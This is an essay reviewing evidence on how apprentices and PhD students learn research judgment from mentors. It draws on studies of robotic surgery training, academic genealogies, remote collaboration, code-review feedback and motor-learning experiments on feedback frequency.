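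Surgeons rarely gave trainees much time at the controls. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports that trainees sometimes got only five or ten minutes. Some robots have two consoles, which let a surgeon share control and take over when necessary, but Beane never saw anyone do this. He told UC Santa Barbara, his university, that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice". Suppose a trainee needs 100 hours of operating to become competent. That takes 50 operations at two hours each, but 600 at ten minutes each.

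Most trainees did not become competent at robotic surgery. A minority did, through what Beane calls shadow learning, meaning practices that broke the norms or policies of surgical training and that trainees pursued largely on their own. His article for IEEE Spectrum, *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), describes three:

- **Premature specialization.** Trainees concentrated on robotics at the expense of everything else, often beginning in medical school and sometimes earlier.
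- **Abstract rehearsal.** They used spare minutes to practise on simulators and watch operations on YouTube, although their teachers valued realistic practice.
- **Undersupervised struggle.** They found situations in which they could operate at the edge of their ability with little supervision.

These practices replaced different parts of the lost apprenticeship without requiring an expert to comment on the trainees' work. A simulator let trainees repeat a movement until they got it right, and videos let them study how experienced surgeons operate. Struggling through a real operation forced them to make decisions and see the consequences.

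These ways of learning had serious drawbacks. Trainees who specialized early gave up general surgical training, and those who operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision exposed patients to risks that the rules existed to prevent. Because trainees learned in relative isolation, others could not easily copy what worked.

Beane watched people learn both open and robotic surgery, which gives his study a comparison that Zuckerman's lacks. The comparison is fairly convincing evidence that the new equipment disrupted training. It is less clear how much each shadow practice helped. Senior surgeons may have left the most able trainees alone at the console, in which case skill was a cause of the practice as well as a result.

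Hospitals can let trainees do some of this practice openly again. A programme at CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, gives trainees practice time at the console after they learn to assist at the bedside. One trainee said the practice is "low stakes" and shows where you might be struggling.

A similar problem could arise in research. If a senior researcher can give experiments to AI agents, a junior colleague's help becomes optional, like the surgical trainee's. The junior colleague may then miss out on the work through which earlier researchers learned to judge experiments, and later have to supervise agents without that experience.

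### Learning without direct feedback

The same few elements recur across these very different apprenticeships. Most of them do not require an expert to assess the learner's own work.

| Element | Examples | Must an expert assess the learner's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching an expert decide | The Glasgow team watching Checkhov refuse to accept a low reading; future laureates seeing which problems their masters chose | No |
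| Doing real work | Building a laser; getting a failed experiment to run; operating with little supervision | No, if the result shows clearly whether it worked |
| Hearing about rejected options | The Russians' earlier trials of other threads; laureates discarding papers that fell below their standards | No, but someone has to mention them |
| Receiving a correction | Checkhov warning that a change would make things worse; Delbrück's message to Benzer | Yes |

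Apprentices seem to learn best by both watching and doing. The Glasgow physicists learned a great deal by watching, but they already had years of experience and could immediately try what they saw. Surgical trainees could still watch robotic operations, but most did not become competent that way.

Apprentices learn more from real work about how to carry out a project than about which project to choose. By testing a laser, its builder can find out whether it works, but not whether it was worth building. To learn to choose problems, apprentices probably depend more on seeing what an expert chooses and hearing why the expert rejected the alternatives. There is the least evidence about rejected options. The Russians' trials concerned materials, and Merton reports only that laureates discarded papers, without showing that their students learned from it.

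Learners who disagree with an expert may also draw out reasons that the expert would otherwise have kept to themselves. *Managing Laboratory Work Through Skepticism*, based on 11 months of fieldwork in one neuroscience laboratory, examines how senior scientists control the work of expert subordinates and how junior scientists legitimately resist their evaluations.

None of these studies compared an hour of watching an expert with an hour of receiving the expert's comments on one's own work. Watching has an advantage when experts are short of time, because they have to make decisions about their own projects anyway and ten students can listen at once. Commenting on the work of ten students takes roughly ten times as long as commenting on the work of one.

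## Career records of PhD students and their mentors

Academic genealogies are databases that record who supervised whom. Researchers have used them to follow hundreds of thousands of students through their later careers, far more than any fieldworker could interview. The databases also contain some evidence about how much attention each student got. But it's hard to tell from them whether a successful student learned anything from the mentor, because good students tend to choose good mentors.

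Counting the prizewinners a mentor has trained can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 5 per cent of very able students and 1 per cent of other students eventually win a major prize, whoever supervises them. If very able students make up 60 per cent of one mentor's group and 10 per cent of another's, then 3.4 per cent of the first mentor's students will win prizes, compared with 1.4 per cent of the second's. The first mentor seems more than twice as good at training prizewinners, but the difference comes entirely from the students each mentor had.

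A mentor's reputation and resources cause a similar problem. A famous mentor can get a student's papers read and recommend the student for jobs, and a rich laboratory can pay for better equipment. Randomly assigning students to mentors would remove the selection problem, but *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) treats this as impossible because it could harm students' careers. Random assignment also wouldn't separate the effect of a mentor's taste from that of the mentor's reputation and resources, since the student would get all of them together.

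### Mentors who looked equally good

Ma and colleagues tried to deal with selection by matching. Their data cover 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who did not but who looked the same on eleven attributes up to the year of the prize, including citations, productivity, number of students and university rank. Mentors who look equally good should attract equally good students, so any later difference between the students might come from a skill that the future prizewinner already had but had not yet been rewarded for.

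The table shows how many times more likely the future prizewinners' students were to succeed than the other mentors' students. All of the prizewinners' students in the comparison graduated before their mentor won the prize.

| Student's later success | Raw ratio | Ratio after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Joins the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
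| Does both and ranks in the top quarter of the field for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The ratios fall so much because the regression adjusts for other differences between the students, such as their own citations and number of co-authors. It may adjust for too much, because good mentoring could lead to more citations.

Ma and colleagues have some evidence that the two sets of students were equally able. Almost the same proportion of each set took first jobs in each of three tiers of university. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students even had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37 for the others, before overtaking them. A mentor's recommendations should help most at the start of a career, so reputation alone can't easily explain this slow start. It would make sense if these students had learned to choose problems that take longer to yield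 results.

However, the mentor's prize might also have helped the students later. To check this, Ma and colleagues looked only at students who graduated at least ten years before the prize, and found that they were 5.7 times as likely to win prizes themselves. These students did not choose the mentor for the prize, but it could still have helped them, since someone ten years past a PhD has most of a career left in which a famous former mentor could nominate them for prizes.

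A bigger problem is that the matching uses only what is in the databases. The comparison assumes that the prizewinner's extra skill doesn't show up in citation counts and that students can't see it either. But a student who reads two mentors' papers and visits both laboratories can see differences that the eleven attributes don't cover, and the best students may be the ones who notice them. The similar first jobs are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out.

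Ma and colleagues think the future prizewinners passed on the kind of tacit knowledge Zuckerman described, including how to choose problems. They did not measure this knowledge, and they call for future research that does.

### Leaving the mentor's topic

Students in the same data did better when they studied different topics from their mentor's and wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. This makes sense if mentors pass on taste, because students who have learned how to choose problems, rather than only the mentor's topic, can do so in a new area.

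I would not advise a student to change topics on this evidence, one might say, and there are at least two reasons for caution.

 

The share of a scientist's papers written with their mentor depends partly on how long their career lasts. A scientist who publishes for forty years will write most of their papers without the mentor, while one who stops after five may have written nearly all of them with the mentor. Ambitious and able students may also be more willing to leave a mentor's topic, so leaving may reflect ability rather than cause success. Ma and colleagues add that co-authorship may hurt students by making them look less independent, which is an effect on their reputation rather than their judgment.

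In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 researchers in the life sciences, mostly neuroscience, who had both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. They used a computer program to measure how similar the abstracts of each researcher and the two mentors were, leaving out papers they had written together. Researchers were more likely to go on to train students of their own if their two mentors' work differed but their own work resembled both.

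Liénard and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of combining ideas, though they note that a person with two very different mentors may also hear about more jobs. They tested two explanations based on selection, that successful trainees move to a more prominent postdoctoral mentor and that they move into a more thriving subfield. Neither improved the model's predictions. They could not test whether more capable people are better at combining two fields.

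The mentors' standing seems to matter at least as much as the ideas. Adding the mentors' training records and seniority improved the model's fit more than adding the measures of what trainees and mentors wrote about. A trainee's odds of continuing in academia were 8.9 per cent higher for each additional person per decade that the postdoctoral mentor trained. Mentors who train more people may be better teachers, but they probably also have more money and contacts.

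Having mentors who think differently can also be risky. *A genealogical approach to academic success*, a study of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, found that PhD students benefited from having several supervisors. When those supervisors thought differently, their students were more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none. Liénard and colleagues would have missed some of these failures because their sample included only people who had reached a postdoctoral position.

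### When students did not choose

The Nazi government dismissed about 18 per cent of Germany's mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). The dismissals changed the quality of teaching available to students for reasons unrelated to the students' talent. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used them to estimate how faculty quality affects PhD students. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 percentage points more likely to become a full professor. It also added 6.3 citations over the student's lifetime.

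This deals with selection much better than matching does, but it leaves unclear what the students lost. A dismissed professor could no longer write letters for them, introduce them to colleagues, or teach them how to choose problems. Losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis is also disruptive, even if the supervisor had poor taste. Students of highly cited professors suffered most, which fits all of these explanations.

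In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of professors' co-authors affected their productivity, but the quality of the local faculty did not. Waldinger's explanation is that young researchers depend on their department because they don't yet have a professional network elsewhere. Another possibility is that established professors have already learned what their colleagues could teach them. We can't tell from the dismissals which explanation is right.

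More direct evidence about research direction comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). During the Vietnam War, its Associate Training Programs gave young physicians a short, intense period of research. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2021) found that this "durably imprinted" the direction of their later work. The physicians seem to have acquired a "translational" style, which connects laboratory findings with treating patients.

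Azoulay and colleagues studied 3,075 medical graduates who applied to an NIH program between 1965 and 1975. They compared participants with applicants who passed the first screening but did not get a place. Participants were twice as likely to choose a career in research. Comparing only applicants who passed the first screening removes much of the selection bias. But the NIH still chose between them, and it may have preferred people who were already keen on research or already had the style it liked. The researchers adjusted for observable differences, but enthusiasm is hard to measure.

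Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the transfer of taste, because it looks at the kind of research people chose as well as their success. It suggests that a fairly short period can influence those choices for decades, though not necessarily for the better. The period was intense, so the study provides little evidence about whether an hour a week would do the same.

### How much attention each student gets

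Students compete for a mentor's time, so a large research group may mean less supervision for each of them. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied how group size relates to students' later careers, using records of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They defined a student's group as everyone the mentor trained within five years before or after the student's graduation. For each graduation year, they compared students from the largest quarter of groups with students from the smallest quarter. They counted students as surviving in academia if they trained at least one person in the next 25 years.

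Students from large groups were much less likely to stay in academia. In physics in 1990, the survival rate was 61 per cent for small groups and 33 per cent for large ones, according to Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*. The final version of the study, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), found the same pattern at institutions of different prestige. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports that the study covers 1.5 million scientists and that survival was 38 to 48 per cent lower for students from large groups between the 1980s and 1995.

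Among those who survived, the order reversed, and students from large groups had more citations and trained more people than students from small groups. Harsher filtering in large groups could produce this result even if they teach no better. Suppose ability follows the same normal distribution in both kinds of group and only the most able students stay. At the 1990 survival rates for physics, survivors from small groups would average 0.63 standard deviations above the mean of all students and survivors from large groups 1.10, a gap of almost half a standard deviation from filtering alone.

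But filtering doesn't explain everything. Xing and colleagues also looked at all the students who graduated between 1990 and 1995, including those who left. In chemistry and physics, students from large groups were more likely than the others to end up training more than about five people. This would not happen if the groups started out equal and the large ones only lost more members, so the large groups must have had some advantage in producing these prolific mentors, such as better students, more money or better training. In neuroscience they had no such advantage.

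The survival gap has several possible causes besides a lack of attention. A professor with twenty students is unlikely to find academic jobs for all of them in the same specialty. Large groups may also have closer links to industry, and a student who leaves for a good company job counts as a dropout here.

Gaps in the records could contribute too. Volunteers fill in the genealogy website. If a mentor's group page lists every student, including those who left research, the group looks large and its survival rate low. If volunteers add only the students who became well known, the same group looks small and successful. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that some relationships are missing, and they control for the productivity and citations of the people involved, but these controls would not fully correct for records that leave out lesser-known students.

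They also tried to measure attention more directly by counting the papers a student wrote with the mentor during training. In large groups, students who survived had more joint papers than students who dropped out. In small groups there was no noticeable difference. This is consistent with mentors of large groups giving their time to a few students and mentors of small groups spreading it more evenly. But a joint paper is also a sign that the project worked, and a busy mentor may give more time to students who are already doing well. Attention may therefore be a result of success as well as a cause of it.

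In the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025), Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, says that competition for the mentor's time may explain the lower survival. After matching students on many other characteristics, the researchers still found that a large group and a more productive mentor each lowered the odds of survival. Sinatra's explanation is plausible, but nobody recorded how many hours mentors spent with students, and the data leave out informal help from postdoctoral researchers and other colleagues. A student in a large group might get less feedback from the mentor but more feedback overall.

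Other records also suggest that having more students makes a mentor less useful to each. Ma and colleagues found that students did worse when their mentor had more students, and when more of the mentor's students had graduated before them. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, had reported something similar for 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured success by how many students a mathematician went on to train. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the links between mentors and students 1,000 times, keeping graduation dates and each person's number of students the same.

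Mathematicians whose mentors trained fewer than three students went on to train 37 per cent more students than expected. When the mentor trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29 per cent more than expected, and students from the last third trained 31 per cent fewer than expected.

Comparing early and late students is useful because they have the same mentors. Reputation and resources usually grow over a career, so if they drove students' success, later students should do better. The decline could be explained by mentors giving each student less time as the years pass, or by a change in who applies. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that ambitious students may seek out prolific mentors early in those mentors' careers. Amaral told Research & Development World (2010) that mathematics gives clean data because mentors there don't co-author their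 students' papers, and that "clearly, mentorship does play a role". The lack of co-authorship removes one confounder, but students' choice of mentor remains another.

The pattern may not hold in other fields either. Liénard and colleagues found that trainees of older postdoctoral mentors were slightly more likely to stay in academia. They suggest that their result could differ because their trainees came from a later period, faced a different job market or all had a second mentor.

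### Frequency and freedom

Group size is only a rough guide to how often a student hears from a supervisor. Shibayama and Kobayashi (2017) studied frequency more directly in *Impact of PhD Supervising Setting*, using a national survey of a cohort of 5,000 people who had earned PhDs in Japan. They report that frequent supervision by several faculty members improved both career outcomes and satisfaction. Selection could bias this result in either direction. Supervisors may meet more often with students who are doing well, which would exaggerate the benefit of meetings, or they may spend extra time on students in trouble, which would hide it.

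Supervisors can meet with students often and still leave decisions to them. *Sustainable development of science and scientists* (Shibayama, 2019) examined how much autonomy 162 professors in Japanese life-science laboratories gave 791 of their PhD students. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term but better in the long term.

This result is what one would expect if students learn judgment by making their own decisions, some of them bad. If professors had instead given freedom mainly to their best students, those students should have done better from the start. But Shibayama did not assign autonomy at random, so it remains possible that independent-minded students asked for freedom, used it for risky projects, and would eventually have done well under any supervisor.

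Supervisors also have a reason to withhold autonomy. A student's early mistakes set back the supervisor's work, while most of the benefit of autonomy comes after the student has left. Shibayama finds that supervisors can make up for these losses through students' labour or the reputation of former students, but that this typically happens when students have had little room to explore. Limited exploration then makes the students' work less original. A supervisor who acts sensibly for the laboratory may therefore train researchers who are good at little beyond carrying out its existing programme.

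The result suggests that the number of comments alone is the wrong target when supervision is sparse. A student gets less practice at judgment from a weekly meeting if the supervisor decides the next experiment than if the student decides and the supervisor asks why. These career records don't show which kind of meeting students had.

### Citations and prizes as measures of judgment

Even a perfect experiment would need a way to tell whether a student had acquired good judgment. These studies mostly count citations, prizes or later students, which depend on more than judgment. A paper may get many citations because its author chose an important question, or because the topic was fashionable, the execution was excellent or the field was large.

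A mentor's reputation also affects how often a student is cited. Times Higher Education's *Junior researchers 'cited more if PhD supervisor is well known'* describes a study that found a positive correlation between mentors' and students' citation impact in nearly all of 22 disciplines. People often attribute this to a "chaperone effect", in which a well-known supervisor helps junior researchers get noticed. Ma and colleagues excluded citations to papers that students wrote with their mentors, but a well-known mentor may also draw attention to a student's independent papers.

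Prizes are also an unreliable measure of taste. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* notes that they generally go to worthy work but not necessarily the best, and have become concentrated in a fairly small network of elite scientists and their students. If belonging to this network helps people win, the students of prizewinners will win more prizes even if their taste is no better than anyone else's.

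The timing of the measurement can reverse the result. Five years after graduation, the students of future prizewinners in Ma and colleagues' study would have looked like the worse-trained group, and Shibayama's more autonomous students also looked worse at first. An evaluation that stops after a few years may therefore penalize the training that works best in the long run.

Career records also omit decisions to abandon a project. A student who recognizes that a project is hopeless and drops it has shown good judgment but gets no credit for it, while a student who continues for another year and publishes a weak paper gets credit for a publication. To judge such decisions fairly, someone would have to record, before the results came in, which options the student had and what the student knew about them.

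## Mentoring at a distance and experiments on feedback frequency

Career records rarely show how many comments a student received or what the comments were about. Software companies have such records because engineers review each other's code in writing before it goes live. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, used an online retailer's code review records to study how feedback changes when colleagues sit further apart. The retailer's engineers were not doing research, but their average age was 29, close to that of many doctoral students. They had been at the company for 1.4 years on average, and many were still learning the job.

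### Comments from nearby teammates

Before the pandemic, some of the company's teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Chance often decided whether a team was split, such as whether a new hire could find a free desk near the rest of the team. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home and this difference disappeared. Emanuel and colleagues compared feedback before and after the closure, using 174,014 comments on code by 1,055 engineers.

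While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9 per cent more comments on each program (about 1.9 more) than engineers whose team was split between two buildings. Once everyone worked from home, this gap shrank by about 1.5 comments. Comments from people outside the team showed no such pattern. If the projects of the teams that sat together had just needed more review, outsiders should have commented more on them too. So proximity probably caused most of the difference.

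An engineer typically wrote two programs a month for the main code base and received 6.5 comments on each, with an average of 16 words per comment. That comes to only about 200 words of written feedback a month, and distance reduced it by about 50 words.

Even so, engineers who had sat with their teams before the closure wrote better code during it, when everyone worked from home and got similar amounts of feedback. They were 2.4 percentage points less likely to add files that someone later deleted, and 3.1 points less likely to introduce a serious bug. The more months they had spent sitting with their team, the better their code was. The extra feedback had already stopped, so this comes close to the test of whether feedback teaches a researcher or only rescues a project.

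The size of the effect is harder to believe. Engineers had to reverse only 3.5 per cent of programs because of serious bugs, so a difference of 3.1 points seems too large for seating alone to explain. Emanuel and colleagues also had no data on code quality from before the closure, so they couldn't check whether the two groups had started out equally good. The 50 words a month can't account for the whole difference either, since teammates who sit together also talk.

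The company deleted some files because the code was a mess and others because it gave up on the feature they were meant to provide. File deletion therefore reflects some bad decisions about what to build, which is as close as this study gets to measuring research direction.

Distance reduced useful comments slightly more than comments in general. Emanuel and colleagues hired outside engineers to rate a sample of comments, then trained a model on the ratings to classify the rest. Comments that the model predicted to be helpful, or to explain their reasoning, fell by more than 20 per cent. Engineers who sat with their teams also asked 48 per cent more follow-up questions, and these exchanges accounted for about half of the extra feedback. A learner who can easily ask why a reviewer wants a change is less likely to infer the wrong reason and apply it to later programs.

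Some groups lost much more feedback than others when the offices closed. Within each group, the table compares engineers who had sat with their team to engineers whose team already worked apart.

| Group | Extra comments lost per program |
|---|---|
| New to the company | 2.0 |
| Young | 2.5 |
| Women | 3.7 |
| Men | 1.0 |
| Neither young nor new to the company | No detectable loss |

Women lost more, partly because they asked fewer colleagues for feedback when they couldn't do it in person, while men hardly changed whom they asked. So a remote mentor who waits for questions may hear least from some of the people who would benefit most, and would probably do better to start the conversation.

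Distance in miles mattered little. Engineers whose teammates were ten minutes away received no more feedback than those whose teammates were in other states. While the offices were open, engineers in the same building exchanged 14.5 per cent less feedback with each other if even one teammate worked in another building, apparently because the whole team then held its meetings online. A research group that adds one remote member may have the same problem unless it keeps some meetings in person.

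Giving feedback also takes time. Senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those who did not, a gap that disappeared when the offices closed. It returned when the company began requiring three days a week in the office. Engineers whose teammates came to the same office then wrote 11.7 per cent fewer programs than engineers with distant teammates, but were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug. Experienced engineers accounted for most of the lost output, and juniors for most of the reduction in serious bugs.

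The company also lost some of the benefit to other employers. During the closure, 1.2 per cent of the engineers who had sat with their teams left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9 per cent of the others. PhD supervisors face much the same problem when they decide how much autonomy to give a student.

### Research teams in different cities

Code review has clearer standards than research. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) studied research directly, using 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020. It counted a team as remote if its members worked in more than one city, and measured whether each paper was disruptive. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the older work it drew on, and as developing existing ideas if they usually cite both.

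Among teams in a single city, 28 per cent of papers were disruptive, compared with 22 per cent when team members were more than 600 kilometres apart. But remote teams also differ in field, size, period and experience. After adjusting for these and for the individual authors, Lin and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 20.4 to 19.5 per cent. The adjustments remove about 85 per cent of the gap. The remaining difference should matter little to a student choosing between an excellent mentor far away and a mediocre one nearby.

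The remaining penalty may no longer exist. VoxEU's *Disrupting science* describes an earlier study, also co-authored by Frey, that followed teams whose members started in one place and later separated. Over the whole period from 1961 to 2020, separating lowered a team's chance of producing disruptive research by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 10 per cent. After 2010 the effect reversed. *Disrupting science* suggests that tools such as Slack and Zoom had made it easier for a team to benefit from each member's local colleagues. But Lin and colleagues report a penalty in every period.

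Following the same team before and after a move controls better for differences between teams, but people don't move at random. After 2010, teams benefited when a member moved to a higher-ranked university, but the careers of researchers who get such offers may already be improving. In both studies, distance used to go with less disruptive work, but it remains unclear whether separating would harm a team today.

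The evidence from citations is inconclusive. Lin and colleagues found that papers by teams whose members were farther apart received more citations over five years, while Physics World's *Remote work expands collaboration networks but reduces research impact study suggests* describes a study in which first-year citations fell with distance.

Who takes part in choosing the idea matters more for mentoring. Lin and colleagues collected authors' statements of who did what from 89,575 papers. When the same scientists moved from on-site to remote teams, the share who helped conceive the research fell from 63 to 51 per cent, while the share who performed experiments barely changed.

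The effect was strongest between senior and junior authors. In on-site teams, two authors had about a 34 per cent chance of having conceived the research together, however much their citation counts differed. In remote teams, the chance was 33 per cent for authors with equal citations but only 23 per cent when one had 10,000 times as many as the other. Junior members of remote teams may therefore often join after someone has chosen the question, and never hear which other questions the team considered. That would be a serious loss, because apprentices seem to depend heavily on hearing why an expert rejected the alternatives.

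However, Lin and colleagues point out that on-site teams may include more students working with their own advisers. A junior co-author in another city is often someone else's student, or a specialist who joined to run one analysis, and the senior author has no particular obligation to spend time with them. The figures don't show what happens to a student whose own adviser works remotely.

Frank van der Wouden and Hyejin Youn studied what researchers learn from collaborating. They used 17.6 million publications by 1.7 million scholars, from 1975 onwards, to infer what each scholar had learned. Scholars learned less from distant collaborators than similar scholars learned from local ones, and HKU Bulletin's *The Distance between Us* (2023) puts the difference at 57 per cent. The advantage of working nearby had grown steadily since 1975, despite email and video calls.

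This result and the VoxEU result could both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Specialists in four cities can write an excellent paper by dividing up the work, but each may learn little about what the others do. Van der Wouden similarly recommends distant collaboration when a project needs people with complementary knowledge, and local collaboration when the aim is to exchange knowledge, as between a supervisor and a PhD student. But publication records are much better evidence that someone has picked up a new subject than that they have learned to judge problems in it.

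Nearby colleagues may also influence researchers in ways that a remote mentor can't replace. *Being together in place as a catalyst for scientific advance* surveyed authors about how much the works they cited had influenced them, and found a strong association between influence and being at the same institution, especially when the colleague's work was very different from the author's own. Authors may simply be more likely to remember the influence of someone they have met. But it's plausible that a seminar on an unrelated topic gives a student ideas that neither the student nor the mentor would have thought to look for.

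### Generating and choosing ideas over video

All of these studies observe people who were not assigned to work near or far from each other, whereas Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav ran experiments with random assignment. In a laboratory at Stanford, pairs of participants thought of new uses for a frisbee or bubble wrap, either in the same room or over video. Andrews (2022) reports in *Thinking Inside the Box* that pairs in the same room came up with 15 to 20 per cent more ideas.

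Each pair then picked its best idea. The video pairs did slightly better at this, according to Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*, which reports 602 participants. Brucks and Levav repeated the experiment with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company, who were proposing real products. Pairs who met in person again produced about 15 per cent more ideas, and their ideas were more varied, but the ideas they submitted were no better than those of the video pairs.

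Brucks and Levav think the cause is where people look. On video, participants kept their eyes on their partner and noticed less of the room, and people who noticed more of the room tended to have more ideas. Brucks suggests turning the camera off while thinking of ideas, but her only evidence is that her students said they felt freer.

The model of choosing among proposals helps explain why fewer ideas did not lead to a worse final choice. Suppose a pair has 20 ideas in person but 17 over video, and the ideas are equally good on average. The expected value of the best idea falls from 1.87 to 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, a loss of 4 per cent. The percentage is the same with an imperfect judge. The real loss is probably larger, because the model treats ideas as independent and ideas raised over video were more alike. Even so, losing three ideas would hurt the final choice much less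 than a moderate drop in the quality of the pair's judgment.

This is encouraging for remote mentors, who spend much of a weekly meeting choosing among options the student already has. It suggests that the student should do most of the brainstorming before the call, perhaps with colleagues in the same building. The experiments did not test mentoring, though. Neither partner was teaching the other, and they chose among new product ideas, without months of confusing results to interpret. Raters also scored the ideas without seeing which would work, so the experiments can't show that people on video calls choose good research directions.

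Alignment research already relies heavily on mentors with little time. Programmes such as MATS and SPAR pair newcomers with working researchers, and SPAR's mentoring is part-time and remote. Counting how many alumni get research jobs is a flawed way to judge these programmes, because the alumni are a self-selected group. The career records have the same weakness.

A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place, like the one Azoulay and colleagues made for young physicians, would be more informative. A lottery among borderline applicants would be better still, and a mentor who can barely separate two applicants loses almost nothing by drawing lots. Programmes could also test the effect of feedback frequency by randomly assigning some students to two short calls a week and others to one long call, keeping the mentor's total time the same.

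### Whether rarer feedback helps people learn

Supervisors with little time might hope that infrequent feedback is good for students. The guidance hypothesis, a well-known theory in motor learning (the study of how people acquire physical skills), makes a similar claim. It holds that feedback after every attempt helps people perform well during practice, but that they come to rely on it and do worse once it stops. People who get feedback on only some attempts should therefore do worse during practice but better afterwards. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* traces the hypothesis to a 1984 paper by Salmoni and colleagues, and notes that researchers had widely accepted that the effect of feedback frequency depends on when performance is measured.

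The guidance hypothesis predicts a pattern similar to Shibayama's result, in which PhD students with more autonomy did worse at first and better later. If experiments had confirmed the hypothesis, it would be easier to believe that autonomy caused the later improvement.

The experiments have not confirmed the hypothesis. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022) combined them in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning* and found no significant effect of reduced feedback during practice, shortly afterwards or after a delay. They also did not find the change in effect over time that is central to the hypothesis. But most of the experiments had far too few participants to detect a realistic effect. McKay and colleagues conclude that robust evidence is lacking, so reducing feedback could still help or harm learning.

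Results differ between individual experiments, as one would expect from small samples. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning in a Postural Control Task in Young Adults* gave people learning a balance task feedback on 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of their attempts. Only the 67 per cent group improved. The paper treats this as support for the guidance hypothesis, but the 33 per cent group did no better than the 100 per cent group, and a single success among four groups could easily be luck. *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning*, an experiment on golf putting, found that feedback frequency had almost no effect.

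No group in the balance experiment did better at a second, similar balance task. This gives reason to doubt that such findings apply to research, because research projects differ from each other much more than two balance tasks do.

Learners may also benefit from choosing when to get feedback. *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) combined 29 studies with 1,147 participants. People who chose when to get feedback did no better during practice than people who didn't, but they did better in later tests and on related tasks. The same may be true of students who decide when to see their supervisor.

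McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) had reached a much less hopeful conclusion about self-controlled practice. They found that researchers had mostly published favourable results. After correcting for this, they estimated an average benefit of about 0.11 standard deviations, which they consider too small to distinguish from zero at present. At that size, the average person who controls their own practice would do better than about 54 per cent of those who don't.

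An experiment with two groups would need about 1,370 people in each to reliably detect an effect of 0.11 standard deviations. The studies that Wang and colleagues combined had about 40 participants each, so each would have roughly a 6 per cent chance of a significant result if the true effect were this small. When so many small studies report clear benefits, selective publication is a more likely explanation than a large true effect.

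Even perfect experiments on putting would not settle how often a research mentor should give feedback. In the golf experiment, the learners could not see where the ball went, so feedback was their only source of information about their errors. A research student also learns from experiments, papers and other students, and a mentor is most useful for questions the student cannot yet answer from these. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) also distinguish the number of times a learner gets feedback (absolute frequency) from the share of attempts that get it (relative frequency). A learner who gets feedback on half of 100 putts receives the same amount as one who gets it on all of 50, but practises twice as much. Halving the number of supervision meetings does not give a student twice as many projects to practise on.

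So the motor learning experiments give supervisors no reason to think that rare feedback teaches better, or that they must comment on everything.

### Feedback that makes people perform worse

What a comment draws attention to may matter more than how often comments come. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from experiments with 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to put the average person who got feedback ahead of about 66 per cent of those who got none. But it made performance worse in more than a third of cases.

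Kluger and DeNisi could not explain the harm by chance or by whether the feedback was positive or negative. They argue that feedback shifts people's attention, so it works better when it directs them to the task and worse when it makes them think about themselves. A student who hears "This plot doesn't rule out the simpler explanation" knows what to work on. Hearing "I expected better from you" mostly gives the student something to worry about, and lavish praise might do the same.

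This idea probably applies to research, where a student can spend weeks worrying about a supervisor's opinion and may get no results in the meantime to correct the impression. If supervision is sparse, a discouraging remark may be the only feedback the student gets that month. Olah's rating exercise should keep students' attention on the ideas, at least if they don't take a rating of 2 out of 10 personally.

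The average of 0.41 is less useful for predicting how feedback will affect a research student. Most laboratory tasks have right answers, so the person giving feedback knows when the learner is wrong. A mentor who comments on a research direction may be mistaken, and then a student who follows the feedback perfectly does worse. The experiments also measured performance, which feedback can raise even when the learner learns nothing.

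### Choosing whom to copy

People can also learn a good method by watching someone who uses it, without comments on their own work. Bill Thompson and colleagues (2022) tested how well methods survive this kind of copying in *Complex Cognitive Algorithms Preserved by Selective Social Learning in Experimental Populations*. Their 3,450 participants had to sort numbers they could not see. Each generation passed its solutions on to the next, for 12 generations in each of 20 populations.

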